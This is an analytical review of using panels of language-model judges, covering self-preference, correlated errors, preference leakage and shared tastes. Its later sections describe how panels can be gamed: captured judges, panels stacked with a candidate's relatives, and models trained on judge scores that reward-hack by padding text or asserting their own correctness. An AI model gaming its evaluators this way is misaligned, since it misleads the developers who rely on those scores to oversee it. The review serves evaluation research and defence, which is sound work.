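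The judges scored the answers separately, so the presence of a Claude or Gemini model could not have changed how GPT-4o-mini scored its own work. The small differences suggest instead that GPT-4o-mini had little self-preference on these tasks. That would explain why excluding same-vendor judges left every ranking unchanged and moved no score by more than 0.016.

*CoEval*'s main claim is that a panel's composition matters more than its size. The supporting experiment measured how consistently the judges scored the same answers, using a reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1. It started with the two judges that agreed most and added the others in order of agreement. Reliability fell from 0.70 with two judges to 0.45 with three and 0.40 with four.

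These figures follow from a standard formula. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is *r*, the reliability of the mean of *k* judges is

*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A reliability of 0.70 with two judges corresponds to an average correlation of 0.54 between judges, and a reliability of 0.40 with four judges corresponds to 0.14. The added judges agreed so little with the others that reliability fell even though the panel averaged over more judges.

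This is good evidence against adding judges indiscriminately, but it has little to do with vendor diversity. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and two very small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B. The full panel, which was the least reliable, covered three vendors, while the best pair covered at most two. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of fairness, since two judges that share a bias will agree.

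Length bias in the same four judges is a better example of biases cancelling out. GPT-3.5 tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score), while SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (+0.23). The correlation between length and the panel's mean score was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that vendor and ability are confounded here, because the OpenAI models were also the stronger judges. They attribute the cancellation to biases that happened to point in opposite directions, and recommend vendor diversity as a convenient proxy for such opposing biases.

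The case for mixing vendors also assumes that judges from different vendors make independent errors. CoEval can weight each judge by how well it agrees with the rest. When Apartsin and Aperstein added three deliberately broken judges to a panel, the plain mean's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.24 to 0.13, and weighting brought it back to 0.23. But when they added five judges with the same systematic error to four good ones, the method gave the five more weight and reversed the ranking. They argue that judges from different vendors are unlikely to share an error in this way. However, Pombal and colleagues found shared mistakes among five families, which suggests that this is at best partly true.

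Neither these studies nor the original test by Verga and colleagues compared a mixed panel with a matched panel from one family. To isolate the effect of the mix, a researcher would need two panels with the same number of judges and similar individual accuracy, one from a single developer and one from several. The researcher would have both panels judge the same outputs on a task with known answers, then report wrong passes separately for each candidate. The mixed panel would not necessarily show less bias, since the largest fall in bias in the résumé experiment came from a panel made up entirely of Llama models.

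## What happens when the judges share their errors?

Most of the voting calculations so far assume that judges make mistakes independently. In practice, judges from different companies often get the same questions wrong, so adding judges improves the panel's verdicts less than it would if their errors were independent. Judges can also share a preference, such as one for text that sounds like a language model, and voting cannot remove a preference that most of them hold.

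### The jury theorem

The case for large panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, *n*, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each picks the right answer with probability *p*, and the votes are independent. Then

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* judges are right. The three-judge formula for a main judge and two co-judges is the same calculation with unequal probabilities.

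If *p*, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. If *p* is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

The theorem requires the judges' mistakes to be independent, which means that if one judge gets a question wrong, another judge is no more likely to get it wrong too. Two good judges will still agree on most questions because both are right, and the theorem allows for that.

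Shared errors limit how much a panel can improve on a single judge. Suppose that 75 of 100 questions are ordinary, and each judge has a 90% chance of getting them right. The other 25 contain a trap, and each judge has only a 10% chance, so each judge is right 70% of the time on average. A panel of nine that decides by majority vote gets nearly all the ordinary questions right, but it gets nearly all the trap questions wrong, which is worse than a single judge would do on them. Overall, the panel is right about 75% of the time, compared with about 90% if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges would not raise the panel's accuracy above 75%, even if there were a thousand of them.

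### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey sampling, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in 1965, converts shared errors into a number of votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of *k* errors has variance σ²/*k*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance rises to (σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance.

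In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured an average correlation (*r*) of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges on one set of questions. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 59% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors were independent.

For three such judges, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7 effective votes. For nine, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges cannot raise the count above 1/*r*, which is about 2.6.

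The formula resembles the one for the reliability of a panel's mean score, but here a higher *r* means a worse panel. In the reliability formula, *r* was the correlation between the judges' scores, and a higher value meant higher reliability. Judges that make the same mistakes also agree with one another, so a panel can look highly reliable while having few effective votes.

### Nine judges from seven families

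Kohli's judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two datasets (MNLI and SNLI), they classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third (AlphaNLI), they chose the more plausible explanation of an event. Kohli took 1,000 questions from each of these datasets, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the most common label as the right answer. Kohli also used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

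To predict how well independent judges would perform, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for questions with low, medium and high human disagreement. He then simulated nine judges that had those error rates but voted independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
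| Panel's actual accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three language datasets, the panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. The best single judge beat the panel on every dataset except MNLI, where the panel led by 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. On MNLI, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also helped.

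Unanimity was weaker evidence of correctness than it might seem. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Changing the prompt's wording or the output's randomness made almost no difference to the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason first reduced that number to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

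Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges disagreed with the most common human label on 51 MNLI questions, but on 22 of those no label had the support of half the people. Ambiguity does not explain the whole problem, because the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The simulation accounts for difficulty only through human disagreement, so some of the gap may come from questions that are easy for people but hard for language models. This distinction matters little to a developer, because the panel is wrong in either case.

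Evaluators can identify the best judge only in hindsight, and it was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge would be on average.

### Can better weights recover the missing accuracy?

One response to shared errors is to replace the plain majority vote. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from how the judges agree and disagree, without seeing the right answers. He also tried weighting each judge by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent, and Dawid–Skene made the panel worse on MNLI. A third method, which chose weights to reduce correlated errors, closed 21% of the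 gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI.

In Kohli's results, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. This is also a weighting scheme, so his conclusion that correlation between judges is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can overcome it seems slightly too strong. Accuracy weighting did not close the gap this much because it spreads the weight too evenly. A judge that is right 84% of the time gets hardly more weight than one that is right 75% of the time, so the weaker judges still outvote it. The effective-votes formula describes an equally weighted panel, and a developer with enough labelled examples can do better by using fewer judges.

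### Thirty-two judges and three ways to count them

A much larger panel had the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges from ten developers on the same three language datasets. Most of the judges were newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By the formula above, the 32 judges had 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, which implies an average correlation between their errors of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine. Part of the increase may come from including up to five models from the same developer.

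They also show that the number of votes a panel is worth depends on what the panel is for. Suppose that 60% of people label a question "follows", 30% "neither" and 10% "contradicts". A judge that answers "neither" and one that answers "contradicts" are equally wrong if the task is to find the majority label. But when the task is to estimate how divided people are, the two answers are wrong in different ways, and a mix of them can bring the panel's distribution closer to the human one.

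For this second task, Li, Yu and Li compared the panel with people drawn at random. If the human shares on a question are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the label shares of *m* random people have an expected squared error of

(1 − *h*₁² − *h*₂² − *h*₃²) / *m*

In the example, the error is 0.54 for one person and 0.27 for two. One random person would have an average error of about 0.454 on the MNLI questions. The 32 judges together had an average error of 0.197, which is what about 2.3 people would have (0.454 / 0.197).

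The third count measures how varied the judges' deviations from the human shares are, again as an equivalent number of random people. The table also includes a check in which a slightly different panel of 32 judges decided whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic.

| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
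| Closeness to the human shares | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The variety count is the highest, but variety alone does not make a panel accurate. Judges can deviate in many different directions and each still be far from the human view, and averaging does not remove what their deviations have in common. On the three language datasets, this common part made up 34% to 44% of the variation in the judges' deviations, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the deviations had been unrelated. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add only 0.04 to 0.12 people to the second count.

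Replacing judges helped more than adding more. For each of four datasets, Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five and the seven most accurate judges, then searched for better panels that replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel with 25% to 56% more variety that was also 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The new judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, while the judges they replaced ranked between first and sixth.

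On SNLI, for instance, the search dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, and Qwen 3.8 Max. It replaced them with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 30th, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last. The strong judges had been making largely the same mistakes, so a weaker judge with different mistakes was more useful. But accuracy rose by only 0.25 percentage points, or two or three questions in a thousand. The search also chose the best of thousands of panels and measured its accuracy on the same questions, which favours lucky combinations. The increase in variety is large enough to take seriously, but the gain in accuracy might well vanish on new questions.

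### Why developers' names are a poor guide

Choosing one judge from each developer did very little to reduce shared errors in either experiment. Li, Yu and Li compared random panels of nine with panels that had at most one member per developer. The restricted panels had the same median variety count on MNLI and a count about 2% higher on the other two datasets. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

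This pattern holds for far more models than have served on panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since a well-written question often has one tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too.

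On Helm, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 2.2 points, while the rate was about 13.5 points higher when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, more than the 5.0 added by the same difference in accuracy. Even though there is no publicly stated link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

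When a judge and a candidate make the same mistakes, the judge can appear to favour the candidate. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a candidate by comparing the candidate's answers with its own. The candidate gets 60 right, including five that the judge got wrong. Both are wrong on another 15, and on nine of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge marks those nine as correct and the five right answers as wrong, so the candidate scores 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of candidates weaker than themselves in this way, especially those from their own family, and underrated more accurate ones.

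Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges generally favour models similar to themselves. Their measure of similarity works like Cohen's kappa, but sets chance agreement at the level expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. It counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong options. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key.

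After controlling for models' true accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The partial correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. The bias was stronger in small judges, which is another reason to check how a small co-judge scores the main judge's text. Part of the correlation probably arises because, as in the last example, a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

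Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that this could undermine panels by making judges less independent. The higher correlations among the 32 newer judges are consistent with that warning, although the two panels differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

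Training a model on another model's output links the two, even when they come from different families. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a Mistral model and a Qwen model on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students. To compute the leakage score, the researchers averaged the win rates a student received from its own teacher and from a rival teacher, then measured how far its own teacher's rate exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would exceed it by 10 points, or 20% of the average.

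For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It depended on how the judge was related to the model that had produced the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
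| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

A Mistral model two generations removed from GPT-4o gained more when GPT-4o judged it than a direct student of GPT-4o gained when GPT-4 Turbo judged it. A developer relying on model names would have expected the opposite. The judges recognized their students' text no better than chance, so self-recognition does not explain the bias. Style and formatting probably explain much of it. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

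One pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had leakage scores close to zero. The score compares two judges with each other, so it would be near zero if neither favoured its own student, but also if both favoured both students' styles equally. In the second case, Llama would be a poor co-judge for GPT-4o.

### Shared tastes

A shared mistake concerns particular questions, and its main cost is accuracy. A shared taste raises the scores of a whole class of candidates, whichever question they answer. Suppose each judge on a panel adds *t* points to any model-written text and a further *s* points to its own. If one of *k* judges wrote the text and the panel takes the mean, then

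undeserved points = *t* + *s*/*k*

With *t* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6, the author's own vote carries a bonus of 0.9 points. The panel's bonus is 0.5 with three judges and 0.37 with nine, and it never falls below 0.3.

A majority vote can strengthen a preference the judges share, even when that preference is for a style. Suppose a model-written and a human-written text are equally good, and each judge independently picks the model's text 70% of the time. By the arithmetic of the jury theorem, a panel of three picks it 78% of the time and a panel of nine 90%.

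The clearest evidence of a taste shared across model families comes from *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, using lists of the products' features. Eight models from four developers then chose between each product's original description and GPT-4's. Seven of the eight chose GPT-4's version 83% to 95% of the time, although six of those seven had not written it. The smallest, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, chose it 53% of the time. Human research assistants, who did not know which description was which, preferred GPT-4's only 28% of the time.

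Laurito and colleagues did not run a panel, but their figures suggest how one might behave. Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B, which come from three developers, chose GPT-4's description over the human one 95%, 89% and 83% of the time, respectively. If their votes were independent, a majority of the three would choose GPT-4's description about 97% of the time. This panel would have no self-preference, since none of its members wrote the descriptions, but it would still reject nearly every human description.

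The same study's second test is harder to interpret. The models also preferred GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers, mostly at rates of 70% to 82%, but so did the human assistants, at 60%, so GPT-4's abstracts may have been better. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) likewise found that people tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had revised, mainly because they were clearer and more exciting.

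In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated unlabelled stories by humans and models on 11 qualities. Their ratings of the two groups differed significantly on only two qualities, both in the models' favour, while an LLM judge's ratings differed significantly on all 11. The judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on at least six qualities, including originality, even though the stories came from different models.

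The taste does not appear in every task. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested a judge that rated how relevant documents were to a search query, and the judge did not give higher ratings to documents that a language model had rewritten. Style may matter less there because relevance is a narrower question than which product to buy or which story is more original. The product experiment also used models from 2024 and a small group of human raters, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current judges behave.

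### Less self-preference without more accuracy

Defenders of panels can fairly reply that effective votes are the wrong measure of how well a panel reduces self-preference. The judges in Kohli's experiment labelled sentences that none of them had written, so he measured accuracy and not self-preference. In the formula *t* + *s*/*k*, the private part of the bias, *s*, is divided by the number of judges, *k*, however strongly their other errors are correlated. A panel of nine judges therefore reduces one member's private bonus to a ninth, even if the panel has only two effective votes.

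Correlation between co-judges can even reduce the main judge's bias, because the main judge casts the deciding vote less often when neutral co-judges vote alike. With a correlation of *r*, they disagree on (1 − *r*)/2 of pairs in which both options are equally good. At *r* = 0.391, GPT-4o's bias in the résumé experiment would fall to about 25 points, compared with 41 for independent co-judges. The same correlation would make the co-judges less useful for correcting GPT-4o's mistakes that don't come from self-preference.

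Whether a panel is worth the loss of accuracy depends on its use. On SNLI, Kohli's panel was 6.5 points less accurate than its best member. The organiser of a leaderboard might accept that loss to stop one developer's judge from deciding the ranking, but someone checking medical answers probably would not.

The reply also assumes that only the main judge has the bias. If two independent co-judges each picked the model-written text 70% of the time when the texts were equally good, adding them would reduce the bias only from GPT-4o's 82 points to 74. If they each picked it 89% of the time, as Llama 3 70B did with the product descriptions, the panel's bias would rise to 94 points.

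## Can a panel be gamed?

Judges can share errors and preferences without anyone planning it, but someone who knows which models are on a panel can also exploit them deliberately. That person might control one of the judges, choose the judges, write in a style they score highly or train a model on their scores. Pooling the judges' scores helps most when a single judge is bad and least when all the judges share a weakness.

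### One faulty or captured judge

A judge can give a false score by accident. For example, if it prints its scores in a form that a program cannot read, the program may record zeros instead. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured how often this happened with 13 open-weight judges. The average rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, failed on 33% of the second dataset's examples.

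A judge can also be captured, meaning that someone with an interest in the result controls it. For example, a developer that runs both a judge and a candidate could change the judge to always give that candidate full marks.

How much the candidate gains depends on the pooling rule. Suppose five judges score a text from one to five, and their honest scores are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If only the last judge's score changes, the results are:

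| Last judge's score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 (favouritism) | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0 (unreadable reply) | 2.2 | 3 |
| 50 (a program misreads "5.0") | 12.2 | 3 |

The mean has no upper limit. If one of *k* judges fails a fraction *a* of the time and gives an average score of *f* when it fails, while the correct score is *q*, then on average

shift in the mean = *a* × (*f* − *q*) / *k*

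To move the mean by *D* points, the false scores have to be wrong by *k* × *D* / *a* points. Adding judges increases the error needed, but a large enough false score can always move the mean by that amount, so Acharya and colleagues call the mean's bias unbounded, even with a single corrupted judge.

A simple check greatly reduces this problem. If the program rejects any score outside the range from one to five, one judge on a panel of five can move the mean by at most 0.8 points, though that is still enough to change many rankings.

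The median depends only on the order of the scores, so a 50 has the same effect as a 5. Acharya and colleagues put the limit on bad judges at half the panel, so the median can withstand one out of three or two out of five. If there are more, the bad judges can set the score.

Below that limit, captured judges can move the median, but only within the range of the honest scores. If the honest scores are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, a captured judge that changes its 2 to a 5 moves the median from 3 to 4, but the mean only from 3.0 to 3.6. A median therefore offers little protection when honest judges disagree widely.

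The median also protects little better than the mean against mild self-preference. A small bonus changes the median only when the biased judge gives the middle score. Among five similar judges with finely graded scores, this happens about one time in five, so a bonus of 0.1 points raises the median by about 0.02 points on average, the same as the mean. The median is safer only when the bonus is large compared with the spread of the honest scores.

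### What the tests of RoPoLL found

Acharya and colleagues used judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. Each judge scored each answer on several qualities, such as correctness and coherence. Their pooling rule, RoPoLL, treats each judge's scores as a point and takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. When judges score only one quality, this is the ordinary median.

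The geometric version helps when a judge's scores look normal separately but not together. If the correct scores on two qualities are 2.5 and 2.5, a judge that gives 0 and 5 stays within the scale on both, but the point formed by its two scores lies far from the other judges' points.

The researchers formed four panels of three judges and replaced up to half of the individual verdicts with false ones. They then measured the typical error (the root-mean-square error) against labels from people or GPT-4. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of false verdict:

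- With wild scores far outside the scale in 40% of verdicts, the mean's error on one dataset was about 4,951 and RoPoLL's was about 9.2. Both are useless on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are wrong on about 35% of answers.
- With scores at random extremes of the scale in 30% of verdicts, one panel's error was 1.18 with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean, a reduction of 19%.
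- With all-zero verdicts, which is what an unreadable reply produces, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 on the panel that the researchers examined at every rate.

In the test with random extremes, the three judges, with a combined 38 billion parameters, beat Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters and an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Acharya and colleagues credit the robust rule rather than the panel itself, but the plain mean of the same three judges also beat the large model.

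This protection adds little error when no verdicts are false. RoPoLL's error was then at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9%. The mean also did slightly better when the researchers replaced verdicts with correct scores plus random noise, because averaging is the best way to remove errors that are as often too high as too low. The ordinary median, applied to each quality separately, did about as well as RoPoLL except with random extremes, so a developer who collects one overall score per text doesn't need the geometric version.

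All the false verdicts in these tests were artificial, and the researchers say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures. They did not measure self-preference. Real judges may fail on the same answers, since the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the dataset. Their theory has a version for correlated judges, but they acknowledge that its probability guarantee has no practical use for a panel of three.

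### Choosing the judges

Whoever selects the panel can favour a candidate without altering any judge, by including judges from the candidate's own model family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a judge from the candidate's own family gave it 6.7 points more support, on average, than judges from other families did. On a panel that averages four judges, replacing one judge from another family with one from the candidate's own would therefore raise the candidate's score by about 1.7 points (6.7 ÷ 4). Replacing two would raise it by about 3.4 points. A candidate with no judge from its own family on the panel gains nothing.

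Dividing each family's own lift by four gives an advantage of 2.1 points for Gemma, 1.9 each for Qwen and Yi, and 0.9 for Llama.

Even so, the average advantage of 1.7 points is larger than the median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval top ten. Awuni and colleagues offer this only as a comparison of scale, because support from their judges and an AlpacaEval win rate are different quantities. It does not prove that one favourable judge would have reordered that leaderboard.

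As more direct evidence, 18.5% of outcomes changed when one of the two candidates had a relative on the panel (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Just removing one family from the balanced panel of four changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%, mostly because that judge has a strong position bias.

These percentages count changes in either direction, so the 18.5% probably includes a good deal of noise as well as favouritism. A dishonest organiser can also exploit noise by trying several panels and publishing the results from one that picks the desired winner. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that measurements like theirs could help someone build a panel that favours one family.

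An organiser who announces the judges before seeing any results gives up that freedom. The announcement also tells candidates whose preferences to write for.

### Writing for the judges

The simplest way for a candidate to game a panel is to write with one of the models on it. In the résumé study, applicants who did this had a clear advantage when that model was the only judge.

A candidate may be able to game a panel without knowing who the judges are. In the earlier example with three judges, a text by a member's model gained 0.5 points, of which 0.3 came from the taste that all the judges shared and 0.2 from the member's private bonus. Someone who writes with an unrelated model still gains the 0.3, which is most of the advantage.

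A model trained on a panel member's output may also get part of the extra score that member gives its own output, as the work on preference leakage found, even if the model's name suggests no connection.

Awuni and colleagues' data suggest that familiar phrasing can help candidates from any family. When an answer was one standard deviation more predictable to the judge than its rival, the judge's odds of supporting it were about 15% higher if it came from another family and 16% higher if it came from the judge's own. A 15% increase in odds would raise an even chance to about 54%. This is a correlation, and predictable text may simply be clearer. A broad measure of stylistic similarity between judge and candidate had no detectable effect, so a general resemblance may not be enough to gain support.

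An automated process can discover what raises a judge's scores without anyone looking for it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to improve the model's score. The rewritten instructions led the model to pad every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favoured, which raised the score without adding substance. The study used a single judge for this, and other judges might not have rewarded the same words. But panel members usually work from the same rubric, so terms that the rubric emphasises could well raise all their scores.

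The deliberate attacks in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) worked only partly, and in some cases hardly at all, on a judge from another model family. A panel therefore probably makes such attacks less successful but doesn't stop them all from working.

### Training on the scores

A model trained on a panel's scores can learn to raise them without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may harm the developers themselves by leaving them with a worse model that scores higher.

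Early tests used reward models, which learn to score individual answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch. The models differed only in their random seed, which set their starting values and their sample of training text. The researchers made five reward models from each language model and pooled the scores of five reward models at a time. These groups resemble a panel from one developer more than a mix of families.

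The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers but often disagreed about which answer was best, and this kind of disagreement makes pooling useful. When two models with different original training each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

When reward models picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, the summary picked by a single model beat the untuned model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their original training and 90% with five that did not. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, also preferred the summaries picked by pooled scores, but its judgments showed more reward hacking.

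Even with pooled scores, the model exploited preferences that the reward models shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that people had rated, but in about half of the assistant's answers after training on the pooled score. Only three of the five reward models had pushed lists that high individually, so averaging preserved the majority's preference. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is harder to fault.

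The rule for pooling scores made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the lowest score and a rule that deducts points when the reward models disagree, and the mean was usually at or near the top. A median protects against one outlying judge, but here the others were wrong in the same way.

Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including one in which all the reward models share a single network and differ only in a small final part. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that these designs lose some of the diversity that made pooling effective.

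### Training against judges from four families

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a test closer to a mixed panel. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Its reward came from the probability that a judge, without seeing the right answer, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was right.

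After judges from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families were added, the reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed, and most of the judges approved the faulty solutions.

This happened even though the pooling rule was fairly strict. It averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, so a solution couldn't score well if even one judge firmly rejected it. For example, if three judges give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is 74.5%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 31%.

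All four judges were small, and one was the model in training, so a panel of much stronger judges might resist gaming for longer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that, within a model family, weaker judges allowed faster reward hacking, which is a particular concern for panels of small, cheap models.

Gaming can't be detected from the training scores alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on a small judge's scores all ended up with very high scores from that judge, but a much larger judge, GPT-oss-120B, gave them lower scores as training went on. The larger judge's scores still declined when the small judge reasoned before scoring, but less severely.

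### Why disagreement among the judges is not a reliable alarm

A developer might hope to notice reward hacking when the judges start to disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose each judge's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part, *c*, and an independent private part, *u*. For a panel of *k* judges that takes the mean,

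variance of the panel's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*k*

average disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*k* − 1)/*k*

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared part does not appear in the second formula. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be for an answer that really was one point better, and no analysis of the scores alone can tell the two cases apart.

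The damage also grows with the amount of searching. If a developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest panel score, that score will on average exceed the answer's true quality by at most

√(2 × *V* × ln *n*)

where *V* is the variance of the panel's error and ln is the natural logarithm. This leaves aside any bonus that the panel gives to every answer to the same question, since it would not affect which answer wins. If the shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the private errors one of 0.6, the upper limits are:

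| Judges on the panel | Best of 4 answers | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Nine judges choosing among 64 answers have a higher limit than three judges choosing among four, so choosing among more answers can more than cancel the benefit of a larger panel. These limits are upper bounds rather than forecasts, and they assume that the judges' errors stay the same size as the search adapts to their scores. Training can easily break that assumption. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training shifts answers toward those that all the reward models misjudge.

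Detecting an error that the whole panel shares requires evidence from outside the panel. A single stronger judge is an imperfect reference, because when it wrongly disagrees with the panel, the panel appears to share an error. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge from outside the panel.

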